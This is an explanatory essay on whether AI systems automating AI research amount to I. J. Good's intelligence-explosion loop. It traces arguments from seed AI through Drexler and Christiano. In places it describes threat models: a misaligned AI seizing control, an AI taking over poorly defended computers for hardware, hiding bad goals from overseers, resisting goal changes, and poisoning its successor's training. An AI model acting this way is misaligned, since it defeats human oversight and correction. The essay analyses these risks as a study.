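# Does automated AI research preserve the classic intelligence explosion argument?

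## The original argument and what automated AI research is

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting one. For decades the idea was discussed mostly outside universities, by futurists, science-fiction writers and a small circle of AI theorists, many of whom came to picture a single program that rewrites itself. AI companies are now pursuing a more concrete version. AI systems already write most of the code inside those companies, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and the leading firms aim to automate the rest of the research too. Is AI that helps build its successors what Good described, and if so, do his conclusions still follow, along with the darker ones that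 later writers added?

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which better AI produces better AI. Seed AI is the older picture of that loop, which theorists worked out between about 2000 and 2014, in which one program understands and rewrites its own design. Automated AI research is the newer picture, in which AI systems do the work of machine-learning researchers and engineers, up to and including building the next model. People use "recursive self-improvement" for both pictures, which causes a fair amount of misunderstanding.

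### Good's argument, step by step

The reasoning in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes only a few sentences. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
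4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good leaves an inference unstated between steps 3 and 4. Because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people could improve on it, and the improved machine would be a better designer still.

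Many people who quote the passage stop just before the proviso in step 5. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted Good in his 1990s essay *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the five steps don't depend on it.

### The premise Good left out

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which doesn't follow from the steps before it. A machine might be able to design a better machine, but the improvements might not be large enough in each generation to produce an intelligence explosion.

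The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the missing premise a name, the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also gave an example of how it might fail. Suppose that a 10% gain in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiply those gains together and the series stalls about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. Now hold every gain at 10%. The 49th generation passes a hundred times the starting level, which is the sort of multiple Chalmers suggests might count as superintelligence. The loop is the same in both cases, and only the rate of return differs. (Both sums take for granted that intelligence is something one can multiply. Chalmers assumes this for simplicity and later shows how to do without it.)

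Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist most closely associated with seed AI, used a nuclear reactor to make a similar point. In a pile of uranium, each neutron causes fissions that release, on average, k further neutrons. The first man-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. If k had been below 1, the reaction would have died away. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), the counterpart of k is the return on thinking that an AI reinvests in better thinking. If that return is well below 1, the process fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth roughly as other technologies have, and if it is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

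Chalmers's evidence for a high return was that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) replies that one case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot establish what happens over many generations. It adds that Turing is an example of design talent rather than intelligence, since plenty of his cleverer contemporaries designed nothing comparable.

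Thorstad expects good ideas to get harder to find as more of them are discovered. US regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. His criticism of the Turing example seems right, but it puts the burden of proof on believers in an intelligence explosion without establishing what the returns in AI research are, and drug approvals can't establish that either. The premise also doesn't have to hold forever. Chalmers points out that a hundred or so generations of steady gains would be plenty.

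### Three claims that later writers drew from it

Good's passage states one strong claim outright and hints at another in its proviso. The later literature contains three.

The growth claim, steps 3 and 4, is that the loop accelerates and carries AI far past human ability. The debate over it is mostly about how fast research gets harder, how much extra research a better AI can do, and how much hardware the work requires. Another question is which abilities grow. Chalmers noted that the argument can apply to any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and that other abilities then explode only to the extent that they improve with it. A system that becomes a superb machine-learning researcher might not become a superb strategist.

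The correction claim is that people will not be able to find and fix wrong goals along the way. Good already touched on this problem with his condition that the machine be docile. Whether the claim holds depends on what people can observe, how much time they have between one system and the next, and whether a fault in one generation shows up before the next inherits it. Chan and colleagues worry that people who do less and less of the research will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems, but they also allow that AI could speed up safety research. Measuring growth rates would help assess the claim, since fast growth leaves less time for correction, but could not settle it.

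The takeover claim is that a misaligned system produced by the loop could seize control from humanity. A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour do not match what its developers and users intend. To seize control, the system would need both bad goals and a large advantage over everyone who might stop it, including people with other AI systems. The argument must therefore also consider rivals, security and defences. Chan and colleagues observe that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. They mainly mean states and companies, but the point also applies to an AI system.

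One can hold any of these without the others. Yudkowsky expected very fast growth, but said that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals. Someone else might expect slow growth and still doubt that developers will catch a well-hidden fault.

### How a company makes a model

To judge whether automated research is Good's loop, we need some idea of what the research consists of. A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, engineers collect data, largely text and computer code, and start a program that gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of chips. This process,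 called a training run, can take three months or more at the leading companies and produces a file of weights.

Further training then makes this raw predictor useful. One important method uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that has to pass tests. As Eryk Salvaggio explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the model produces attempts, the checker marks them, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. The method works well for mathematics and coding, but Salvaggio, a sceptic about the loop, doubts that gains on checkable tasks will carry over to everything else that self-improvement needs.

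Most of the labour goes into deciding what the next training run should look like. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who design possible improvements, write tests to judge them, build the infrastructure to try them at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. All of this work uses compute, the hardware on which companies train models, test ideas and run AI systems. Developers usually try an idea on a small model first, because a full-sized trial costs too much, and then have to guess whether the result will hold at full size.

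AI agents, meaning models that can run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves, now do much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). In engineering, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and they can work toward a goal without being given a method. In research, they match or beat skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments. Anthropic has also had agents take an open problem in AI safety from hypotheses through to results, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

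People still lead in choosing what is worth doing. OpenAI found that during 2026 its researchers' agents spread from writing code to troubleshooting and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. People there still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up a system. Anthropic doubts that this gap would stop the loop. It thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that a researcher who only sets directions can steer far more work than before. This is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

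### A program that edits itself, and agents that train a successor

In the seed AI picture, a program improves itself. It reads its own code, finds a better way to do some part of it and installs the change, which makes it slightly better at programming. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, such a system rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

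An agent at an AI company edits training code, data, tests and experiments, and this work goes into a separate model, the successor. The agent's own abilities sit in its weights, and neither the agent nor anybody else can read billions of weights like lines of a program and correct the faulty ones. The agent is therefore no better after the job than before it. If the successor turns out well, the company sets copies of it to work on the next model. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor with no human help, and says that it has not reached that point. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, a fair question, since the process produces another model.

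The difference has practical consequences. The agents, their experiments and the successor's training run all draw on the same compute, so using more for one leaves less for the others. A long training run delays every cycle. Company staff could check results or stop the process at several points, if they choose to. The successor gets its behaviour from its own training, so each generation can acquire wrong goals anew. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system would deliberately "poison" the development of the next one.

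In some ways the two pictures are closer than this suggests. Companies can improve one model repeatedly with further training, without starting a new run from nothing, which is more like a system upgrading itself. Automated research can also grow by adding more researchers, which the image of a lone self-editing program tends to hide. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could stand in for about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They reckon it could generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words in which models produce text) per day, and that a model uses about 500,000 for a working day of research. The estimate assumes agents of expert standard that cost no more to run than today's, and 20 million researchers would certainly get in each other's way, but the companies now employ only thousands of human researchers. Chalmers notes that Ray Solomonoff,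 an early AI researcher, was already discussing a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers in 1985.

Good described a line of successors rather than a program that edits itself. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. When Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retold the argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good's machines became "smart enough to make themselves smarter", which changes designing a better machine into improving oneself. In this respect, an AI company in 2026 is closer to Good's text than seed AI is. It is further from Good's text in its starting point, because Good starts with a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, whereas today's agents began contributing to AI research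 well below that level, and people still set their goals. Chalmers allowed for an early start in principle, since the recursion needs only a system able to produce a better one, but in 2010 he knew of no clear example below the human level.

### Four positions

The same-loop view is that automated research changes how AI improves, but the claims about growth, correction and takeover still hold. AI systems do the designing and each generation supplies better designers, so what Good said about the result still applies. On this view, training runs and company procedures belong to the current stage, and better AI will shorten or remove them.

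Others accept the loop but dispute its consequences. This is the main form of the changed-conclusions view, which holds that automated research weakens or alters at least one of the three claims. A process that goes through separate models, test results and staff decisions might give people many intermediate systems to learn from, an expectation known as gradualism. The agents that speed up other research could also work on alignment, which is one reason OpenAI gives for building them. But the change may not be reassuring, because if agents take over the work through which people used to notice faults, the correction claim could be stronger than it was for a single program under close watch.

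A different objection is that the loop itself may depend too heavily on things that AI researchers cannot produce by thinking: chips, electricity, real-world data and time for experiments to finish. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training-data company Mechanize, argued along these lines in Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*. He said that automating the research effort would be useful but would not by itself drive enormous progress. He also said that AI was very far from doing fairly simple software engineering unaided. That claim has not held up well, but his point about inputs doesn't depend on it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought who takes the prospect of an explosion seriously, called limited compute the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone. This objection also changes the growth claim, so it broadly belongs to the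 changed-conclusions view, but the claim here is that the loop is too weak to begin with.

Finally, some hold that the danger does not depend on a self-improvement loop. A system with wrong goals and enough ability to act on them would be dangerous even if human researchers had built it at an ordinary pace. An intelligence explosion would change when the danger arrives and how much warning people get. Chan and colleagues write that an explosion could "bring forward" risks such as loss of control, which implies that those risks would also arise with slower progress. On this view, refuting the growth claim would mean there is more time, but the correction and takeover claims would still need an answer.

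## 2000 to 2014: a program that rewrites itself

Good described a line of machines, each designing the next, but wrote little about how they would do it. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky tried to explain this while working at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). No AI could then do useful programming, let alone research, and for more than a decade people argued about self-improving AI mostly from analogies with evolution, economic history, chess and compound interest.

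### Seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) expected that programmers would have to build a seed AI with some general intelligence, however weak, before self-improvement would matter.

Yudkowsky's main distinction was between weak and strong self-improvement. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver of roughly constant ability works on a growing pool of material. Human culture is an example: each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to find, so knowledge has grown exponentially, but the brains that find it have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains make the improver itself more capable. Yudkowsky concluded that human history is a poor guide to how fast a seed AI would improve. Its progress might be slow at first, because the AI is still weak, and might later be much faster than culture's has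 ever been.

He described four stages in how programmers and the AI would share the work:

1. The AI tidies code about as well as an optimizing compiler, a standard tool that makes programs run faster without redesigning them.
2. It understands a handful of its own parts and improves them, but too little to speed up the project.
3. It does a significant share of the work, while almost all overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity.
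4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time.

At some point beyond these, each round of improvements lets the AI find enough new ones to keep going without people. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where the effect of the first push depends on how the others are arranged. He wrote that nobody had any idea where that point was or how fast progress would be after it.

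On this scale, the AI companies of 2026 are at about the third stage, with agents writing most of the code and people directing the work. The stages describe an AI working on its own parts, but they fit agents working on a successor nearly as well.

Yudkowsky had several reasons to expect a seed AI to improve itself greatly once it started. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because they did not evolve to perceive code directly, while an AI could have a built-in sense for it. An AI could also add hardware. Hominids took about five million years to evolve a prefrontal cortex about six times the size expected for a primate of our build. In 2002, computing power per dollar was doubling every eighteen months, a rate that gives a sixfold increase in 3.9 years.

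He also expected AIs to pool their thinking far more closely than people can. He observed that six people have a moderate advantage over one person, but one person has a much larger advantage over six chimpanzees, so a project might never choose to split its hardware among several AIs. AI companies have since done the opposite by running very many copies of the same model.

### What closing the loop was meant to change

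People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years, and knowledge has fed on knowledge without an explosion of the kind Good had in mind. Why should AI be different? Yudkowsky gave his answer in a 2008 essay that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.)

Yudkowsky answered that in all earlier progress, the process doing the improving was on a protected level, out of reach of its own products. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but its own method changed only a few times, with inventions such as cells and sex. Human brains produced science, which has taught people some better habits of thought but has not rewritten the brain. He compared this to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend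 to lie near better ones. The search reaches better islands, but its way of jumping never changes. An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would have no protected level, because it could improve every part of the process doing the improving.

He put the same idea in terms of money in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another 2008 essay. A friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. After fifty years he has collected $25,000 and still has his $10,000. Had he reinvested every payment at the same 5%, he would have about $115,000. His gains grow linearly if he spends the interest (y = mt) and compound if he reinvests it (dy/dt = my). Yudkowsky compared a compiler that optimizes itself to the friend who buys one bond. The compiler gets faster once, but its output is the same as before, so a second pass gains nothing.

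Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that once a system's improvements make it better at improving itself, progress should either peter out or explode, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

This is the weakest step in the argument, and readers of the post attacked it. One pointed out that in dy/dt = my the rate m can take any value, so no line separates slow growth from fast. A constant m also gives only constant percentage growth, as in a savings account, so an explosion requires m itself to rise. Yudkowsky replied that people mistake the narrow range of speeds they are used to for the full range, just as they might forget that most of the universe is far too hot or too cold to live in. Another reader answered that AI would start within that narrow range because people would do all the early work of improving it, possibly for many years,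 and that it would still need the human economy afterwards. Automated research has begun this way, with people doing most of the work and handing over more of it each year.

*Hard Takeoff* also contains ideas that don't depend on the keyhole argument. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already thought of. It then gets 10,000 times the computing power by renting computers or taking over poorly defended ones across the internet. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on the larger hardware too. Yudkowsky also expected the real explosion to start when the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. Automated research aims at the same threshold, although he imagined a single program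 reaching it.

### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky's main opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson accepted that growth could speed up enormously. He saw history as a series of growth modes, with sharp accelerations when humans, farming and industry arrived, and he thought past trends could be used to estimate the next acceleration. Yudkowsky took the estimate to mean an economy that doubled about once a month. They disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everybody else.

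Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and reveals itself only when it can undercut most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team worked on that plan for years, and in 1968 showed the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have saved them, because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders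 and users.

Hanson also argued that a winner's gains spread when competitors can copy each other's work, share standards and buy one another's parts. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, which he took as a good sign for the next transition.

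Yudkowsky's best argument was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and he thought groups of people would compare just as badly with a single larger mind, because a thousand scientists who share a literature and talk to each other cannot connect the contents of all their papers the way a single mind that had read them all could. Engelbart improved his team's tools but not their brains, so on this view he never completed the loop of self-improvement. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart shared with fellow scientists.

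Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools do. He also tested the theory of protected levels against history. The theory implies that the largest jumps in growth came when the improver itself changed, as with human culture, and that the next largest came with writing and science. But the three latest transitions seem to have been similar in size. Writing arrived at roughly the same time as farming, yet few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. For industry, he guessed that networks of specialists mattered more than a scientific way of thinking, which had appeared many times before.

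In a later post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson reduced the dispute to whether AI progress is unusually lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large advances. A team that finds one large advance could leap ahead, but studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small advances. In *How Different AGI Software*, he added that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion within one project must believe that ordinary experience with software is a poor guide to the software behind the first human-level AI.

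Hanson was closer to right about how AI would reach its present state. Several companies reached it with large teams, similar methods and many small improvements. That doesn't settle what happens once AI does most of the research, which is the period Yudkowsky was writing about. UberTool, which Hanson presented as a plan that needed a lot of justification, now reads like a rough description of an AI company that keeps its best models for its own researchers, though AI companies also sell their tools.

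### Evidence about the returns on thinking

The debate stalled partly because both sides read the same history differently. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky proposed that each side draw its own curve of how much ability a system gains from the thinking it reinvests, and say which historical observations would refute that curve. He discussed human evolution, chess programs and computer chips, all of which he had used in 2008.

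Hominid brains grew about fivefold in around five million years. Yudkowsky argued that selection pressure was roughly constant throughout, and that the later steps don't seem to have taken exponentially more time than the earlier ones. If so, intelligence did not get drastically harder to improve as it approached the human level. This is the most interesting of the three cases because it concerns general intelligence rather than a narrow skill. But he wrote in a 2002 paper that each advance in intelligence and language tended to increase the selection pressure for more. That weakens the case, because increasing pressure could hide increasing difficulty. There is also a selection effect, since only a lineage that evolved enough intelligence could produce anyone to ask the question.

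The evidence from chess is mixed. A program that searches through possible moves usually needs exponentially more computing for each fixed gain in playing strength, while people seem to improve roughly in proportion to the time they study. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky attributed the difference to method. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched the raw tree of moves, while Kasparov relied on regularities in the game. Returns on computing therefore depend on how good the algorithm already is. A much later comment on *Foom and Doom 1*, a post about the same dispute, estimates that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. That is a modest increase for such a large gain, but Go has fixed rules and a program can easily test its ideas by playing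 itself.

The argument about chips was a thought experiment. Computing power doubled about every eighteen months while the people designing the chips thought no faster than before. If the designers instead ran on their own chips, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling and need nine months for the next, then four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky didn't take this endpoint literally, and nobody should, but he thought it would be odd if progress kept its old pace when the computers doing the research were themselves improving.

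The sum treats thinking as the only input. If building a factory and testing a chip take a year however fast the designers think, the doubling time soon reaches a one-year minimum. The chip industry has also hired far more researchers over time, so a steady doubling may hide falling returns per researcher. None of the three cases measures the return on AI research itself, which economists first tried to measure about ten years later.

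### The argument without the self-editing program

Chalmers had meanwhile made a version of the argument that doesn't require a program to edit itself. He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond the human level, and then to superintelligence. This relied on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Having children is not such a method, but he thought machine learning probably is, because anyone who trained a human-level AI could soon improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. After that, the argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that better designers make proportionally better designers, which applies whether they design a new machine or edit a copy of themselves.

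Chalmers's premise specifies how far each generation gets beyond the last, but not how long a generation takes. Ten-percent gains satisfy it whether they come every decade or every week, so someone could accept all of his reasoning and still expect people to have plenty of time between steps. He thought this premise was the most promising place to attack his argument. In his 2012 reply to the 26 contributions in a symposium on the argument, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on it.

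Speed was the subject that the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his formula as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. Bostrom called a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

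A worked case shows what the formula can and cannot do. Set intelligence, I, at 1, and let a team of people supply one unit of optimization power every year against a recalcitrance of 2. Intelligence rises by half a unit a year and reaches 6 after ten years. Now let the system replace the team, and let its optimization power equal its own intelligence. The outcome depends on what happens to recalcitrance as the system improves:

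| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 1.6 | 12 | 148 |
| Rises in step with intelligence (2 × I) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Rises with its square (2 × I²) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Falls as intelligence rises (2 ÷ I) | 2 | infinite from year 2 | – |

The system does all of its own improving in every row. In the second row it progresses steadily without accelerating, but it still beats the human team, which would have reached only 3.3 against the same rising difficulty. In the last row the numbers go to infinity after two years, so in practice the model no longer describes anything.

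Bostrom gave no measurable definition of intelligence, which is a problem because the shape of the growth curve depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential growth in the first row becomes a straight line. Thorstad later made specifying the growing quantity the first requirement for any claim of this sort. The economic models of the 2020s mostly used the efficiency of AI software as that quantity.

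A reader in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found Bostrom's case for a fast transition weak for a different reason. The reader argued that the best reasons to expect low recalcitrance were stocks of unused hardware and unread text that an AI could suddenly exploit, but that these were one-off gains AI developers had probably already used up. The case then depended on a huge rise in optimization power, first from people rushing into the project and then from the system itself.

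### Goals that might not survive

The growth claim does not cover what a self-improving AI would want. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that an AI's goals would have to survive "drastic changes" in its intelligence, world-view and design. An AI that understood its own goal system could alter any part of it, so a rule inserted by programmers might not last through many rounds of rewriting if the AI had no reason of its own to keep it. He proposed designing an AI that treated correction as desirable, so that it would help repair the mistakes its programmers would almost certainly make.

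He reached this position partly by deliberate pessimism. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half as many cars as expected, but the engineer designing it should assume ten times as many. He thought safety researchers should likewise assume a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, no human input while the AI changes itself, and no second chance after a serious error, a point he returned to in a 2025 book with Nate Soares. But he also wrote that he thought a single AI improving extremely fast was the most likely outcome, so he was not assuming it only as a precaution.

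His list of easy conditions included neural networks that cannot read themselves, because an AI of that kind would lack the skill to rewrite its goals or to resist when programmers changed them. His list of hard conditions included thinking that people cannot observe, because the AI could probably hide bad goals if it tried. Present-day models meet both conditions, because neither they nor people can read their weights. The particular way he expected goals to shift is therefore less likely today, but a shift is as hard to notice as he feared.

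### Which assumptions the argument needs

The texts of this period bundle together several assumptions that automated research may or may not share. Sorting them shows what each one supports.

| Assumption | Where it appears | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rewrites itself | Yudkowsky (2002) and his 2008 essays | Improvement in hours or weeks with no new training run; an AI editing its own goals |
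| One system or project pulls far ahead | Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate | Takeover by outrunning every rival |
| The leader keeps its methods secret | Hanson's UberTool | A lead that lasts |
| The AI starts on little hardware, with much more within reach | *Hard Takeoff* | A sudden jump that few people see coming |
| Better AI produces better AI, with high enough returns | Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2013) | The growth claim |

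The growth claim needs only the assumption in the last row. Automated research keeps that assumption, though the returns are still in question. It drops the assumption of little hardware, since the companies doing this research own some of the largest computer clusters in the world. Accordingly, people who model these questions now use the vocabulary loosely. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, "recursive self-improvement" covers everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it.

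The correction and takeover claims depend much more on the other rows. If AI doesn't rewrite itself, people get training runs and test results between one system and the next, and if no single project dominates, a misaligned AI has rivals. Hanson also argued that researchers who try to keep one system's values from drifting seem to expect one main system, and that the same aim would require strong global governance in a world of many similar AIs. Yudkowsky, however, did not think having many AIs was safer. In 2001 he put it among the hard conditions, because one bad AI among millions might do severe damage.

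In 2008, a reader of *Hard Takeoff* saw roughly where the self-rewriting assumption would fail. The reader suspected that a real AI's working code would be small and already well optimized, and that its mind would be a vast collection of learned numbers that the AI could not understand well enough to improve. The AI could still build a better AI, but it might not be able to improve itself. Another commenter thought this made little difference, except that an AI starting from scratch might find it harder to give the new system the same goals. The first reader had also noticed that the parent AI might then face the same dilemma over its descendant's friendliness that people faced over the parent's.

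## 2018 to 2022: gradual progress, and improvement without a self-improving agent

By 2018 the most capable AI systems were neural networks, whose weights nobody could improve by hand. People who doubted in 2008 that an AI could rewrite itself were right about the kind of AI that would be built. Anyone who still expected an intelligence explosion had to explain where the improvement would happen, if not inside a single program.

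### Drexler's loop

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thought recursive improvement would happen in the research process as a whole. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he quotes Good's argument and agrees with it. New AI systems come out of research and development, which he defined in slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), as "a bunch of tasks to automate". He argues that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, it can eventually take over all of these. Each task it takes over speeds up work on the rest, until development runs at a pace with "no obvious limits".

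Drexler thought the early stages were already under way. Programs could search for better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but even a program that only tests people's ideas faster speeds up the loop. He complained that many people had become complacent because they assumed an explosion had to wait for a self-improving agent.

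He accepted the growth claim but rejected the picture of the loop as one AI agent, with goals of its own, that keeps transforming itself. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. Combining them in one agent would not make any of them easier, and the builders would also have to make the parts work as a tightly integrated, autonomous whole. An advanced research process might one day produce a self-transforming agent, but it doesn't need one to run.

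Drexler's favourite example was translation. If a company wants a better translator, one service can gather data from all the copies in use, another can propose changes to the training, and others can train and test a new version, which the company uses to replace the old one. The translator never modifies itself and doesn't need to know anything about AI development. It might need enormous knowledge of the world, including history, psychology and engineering, to translate well. But its task ends once the text is translated, so it has nothing to gain from protecting itself or acquiring resources. On this view, a dangerous drive for survival and power comes from goals that reach indefinitely into the future, and a very intelligent system need not have such goals.

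He also argued that fast progress need not reduce oversight. Basic research, such as finding better algorithms, could run quickly with little human guidance because it doesn't act on the outside world. Applications do, but they are outside the fast inner loop of research, and their developers want human guidance anyway because a product has to do what its users want.

This seems to me the weakest part of Drexler's case, because the inner loop produces the methods that train every application. If a new training method makes models better at hiding their mistakes, the fault gets into all of them, and it enters where people are paying the least attention. Drexler would presumably answer with testing, since a stable product with a specific purpose is fairly easy to test before release, but testing works better for a translator than for a system that does almost anything.

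### Would people build agents anyway?

The standard reply to Drexler is that agents are more useful. A business owner would rather tell one system to make the business profitable than use many separate services and combine their results. An agent that can plan and act for days also needs less of its owner's time. If agents are more useful, companies that sell them will beat companies that sell narrow services, even though Drexler's arrangement is safer.

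Drexler anticipated much of this. He wrote that people would want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and the services he described included developing agents for particular tasks. He objected to agents that transform themselves without limit. He thought the incentive to build those was "remarkably small", because anyone able to build one could more easily build a set of services that develops new services on request and does everything useful the agent could do. He also expected competition to push people into handing over fast tactical decisions but not strategic ones, where speed matters less and people have time to weigh advice.

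Events have favoured the reply on agents and Drexler on self-transformation. AI companies now use the same general-purpose models to translate, write code and run experiments, and they use them as agents on long tasks, which is far from Drexler's collection of specialised systems. In a 2023 post, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model of how AI development works still fitted reality quite well. He had a point, because companies still make each new model through a process that involves many agents, tests and staff, and no agent upgrades itself.

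But Drexler's argument that the loop was safe depended on its parts having bounded tasks, and an agent working for days towards a loosely defined goal is less bounded than a translation service. He also hoped that separate services could check one another. If copies of one model do the research, write the tests and watch for trouble, they all share that model's faults.

Drexler also warned that powerful AI services could help people build dangerous agents or cause harm in other ways, and that extreme risks, though easier to avoid than people thought, could arrive sooner than they expected. He holds a changed-conclusions view, which keeps the growth claim but treats the problems that the correction and takeover claims describe as avoidable if people organise the work well.

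### A slightly worse system comes first

The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is usually called "takeoff". In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm, with no sudden breakthrough by a small group.

He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing very quickly. Part of his reasoning is that if it is worth raising a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely make its owners extremely rich.

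He applied the same idea to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. An AI that speeds up research by a tenth will come before one that doubles its speed, and people will see the feedback loop start slowly.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of the world economy. There will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output has been growing at 3 to 4% a year, which doubles it about every twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Three invented growth paths show how the definition works:

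| Growth in world output, years 1 to 10 | First four-year doubling complete | First one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 25, 35, 50, 70, 100% | Year 7 | Year 10 | Slow |
| 4% for seven years, then 30, 60, 100% | Year 9 | Year 10 | Slow |
| 4% for nine years, then 100% | None before year 10 | Year 10 | Fast |

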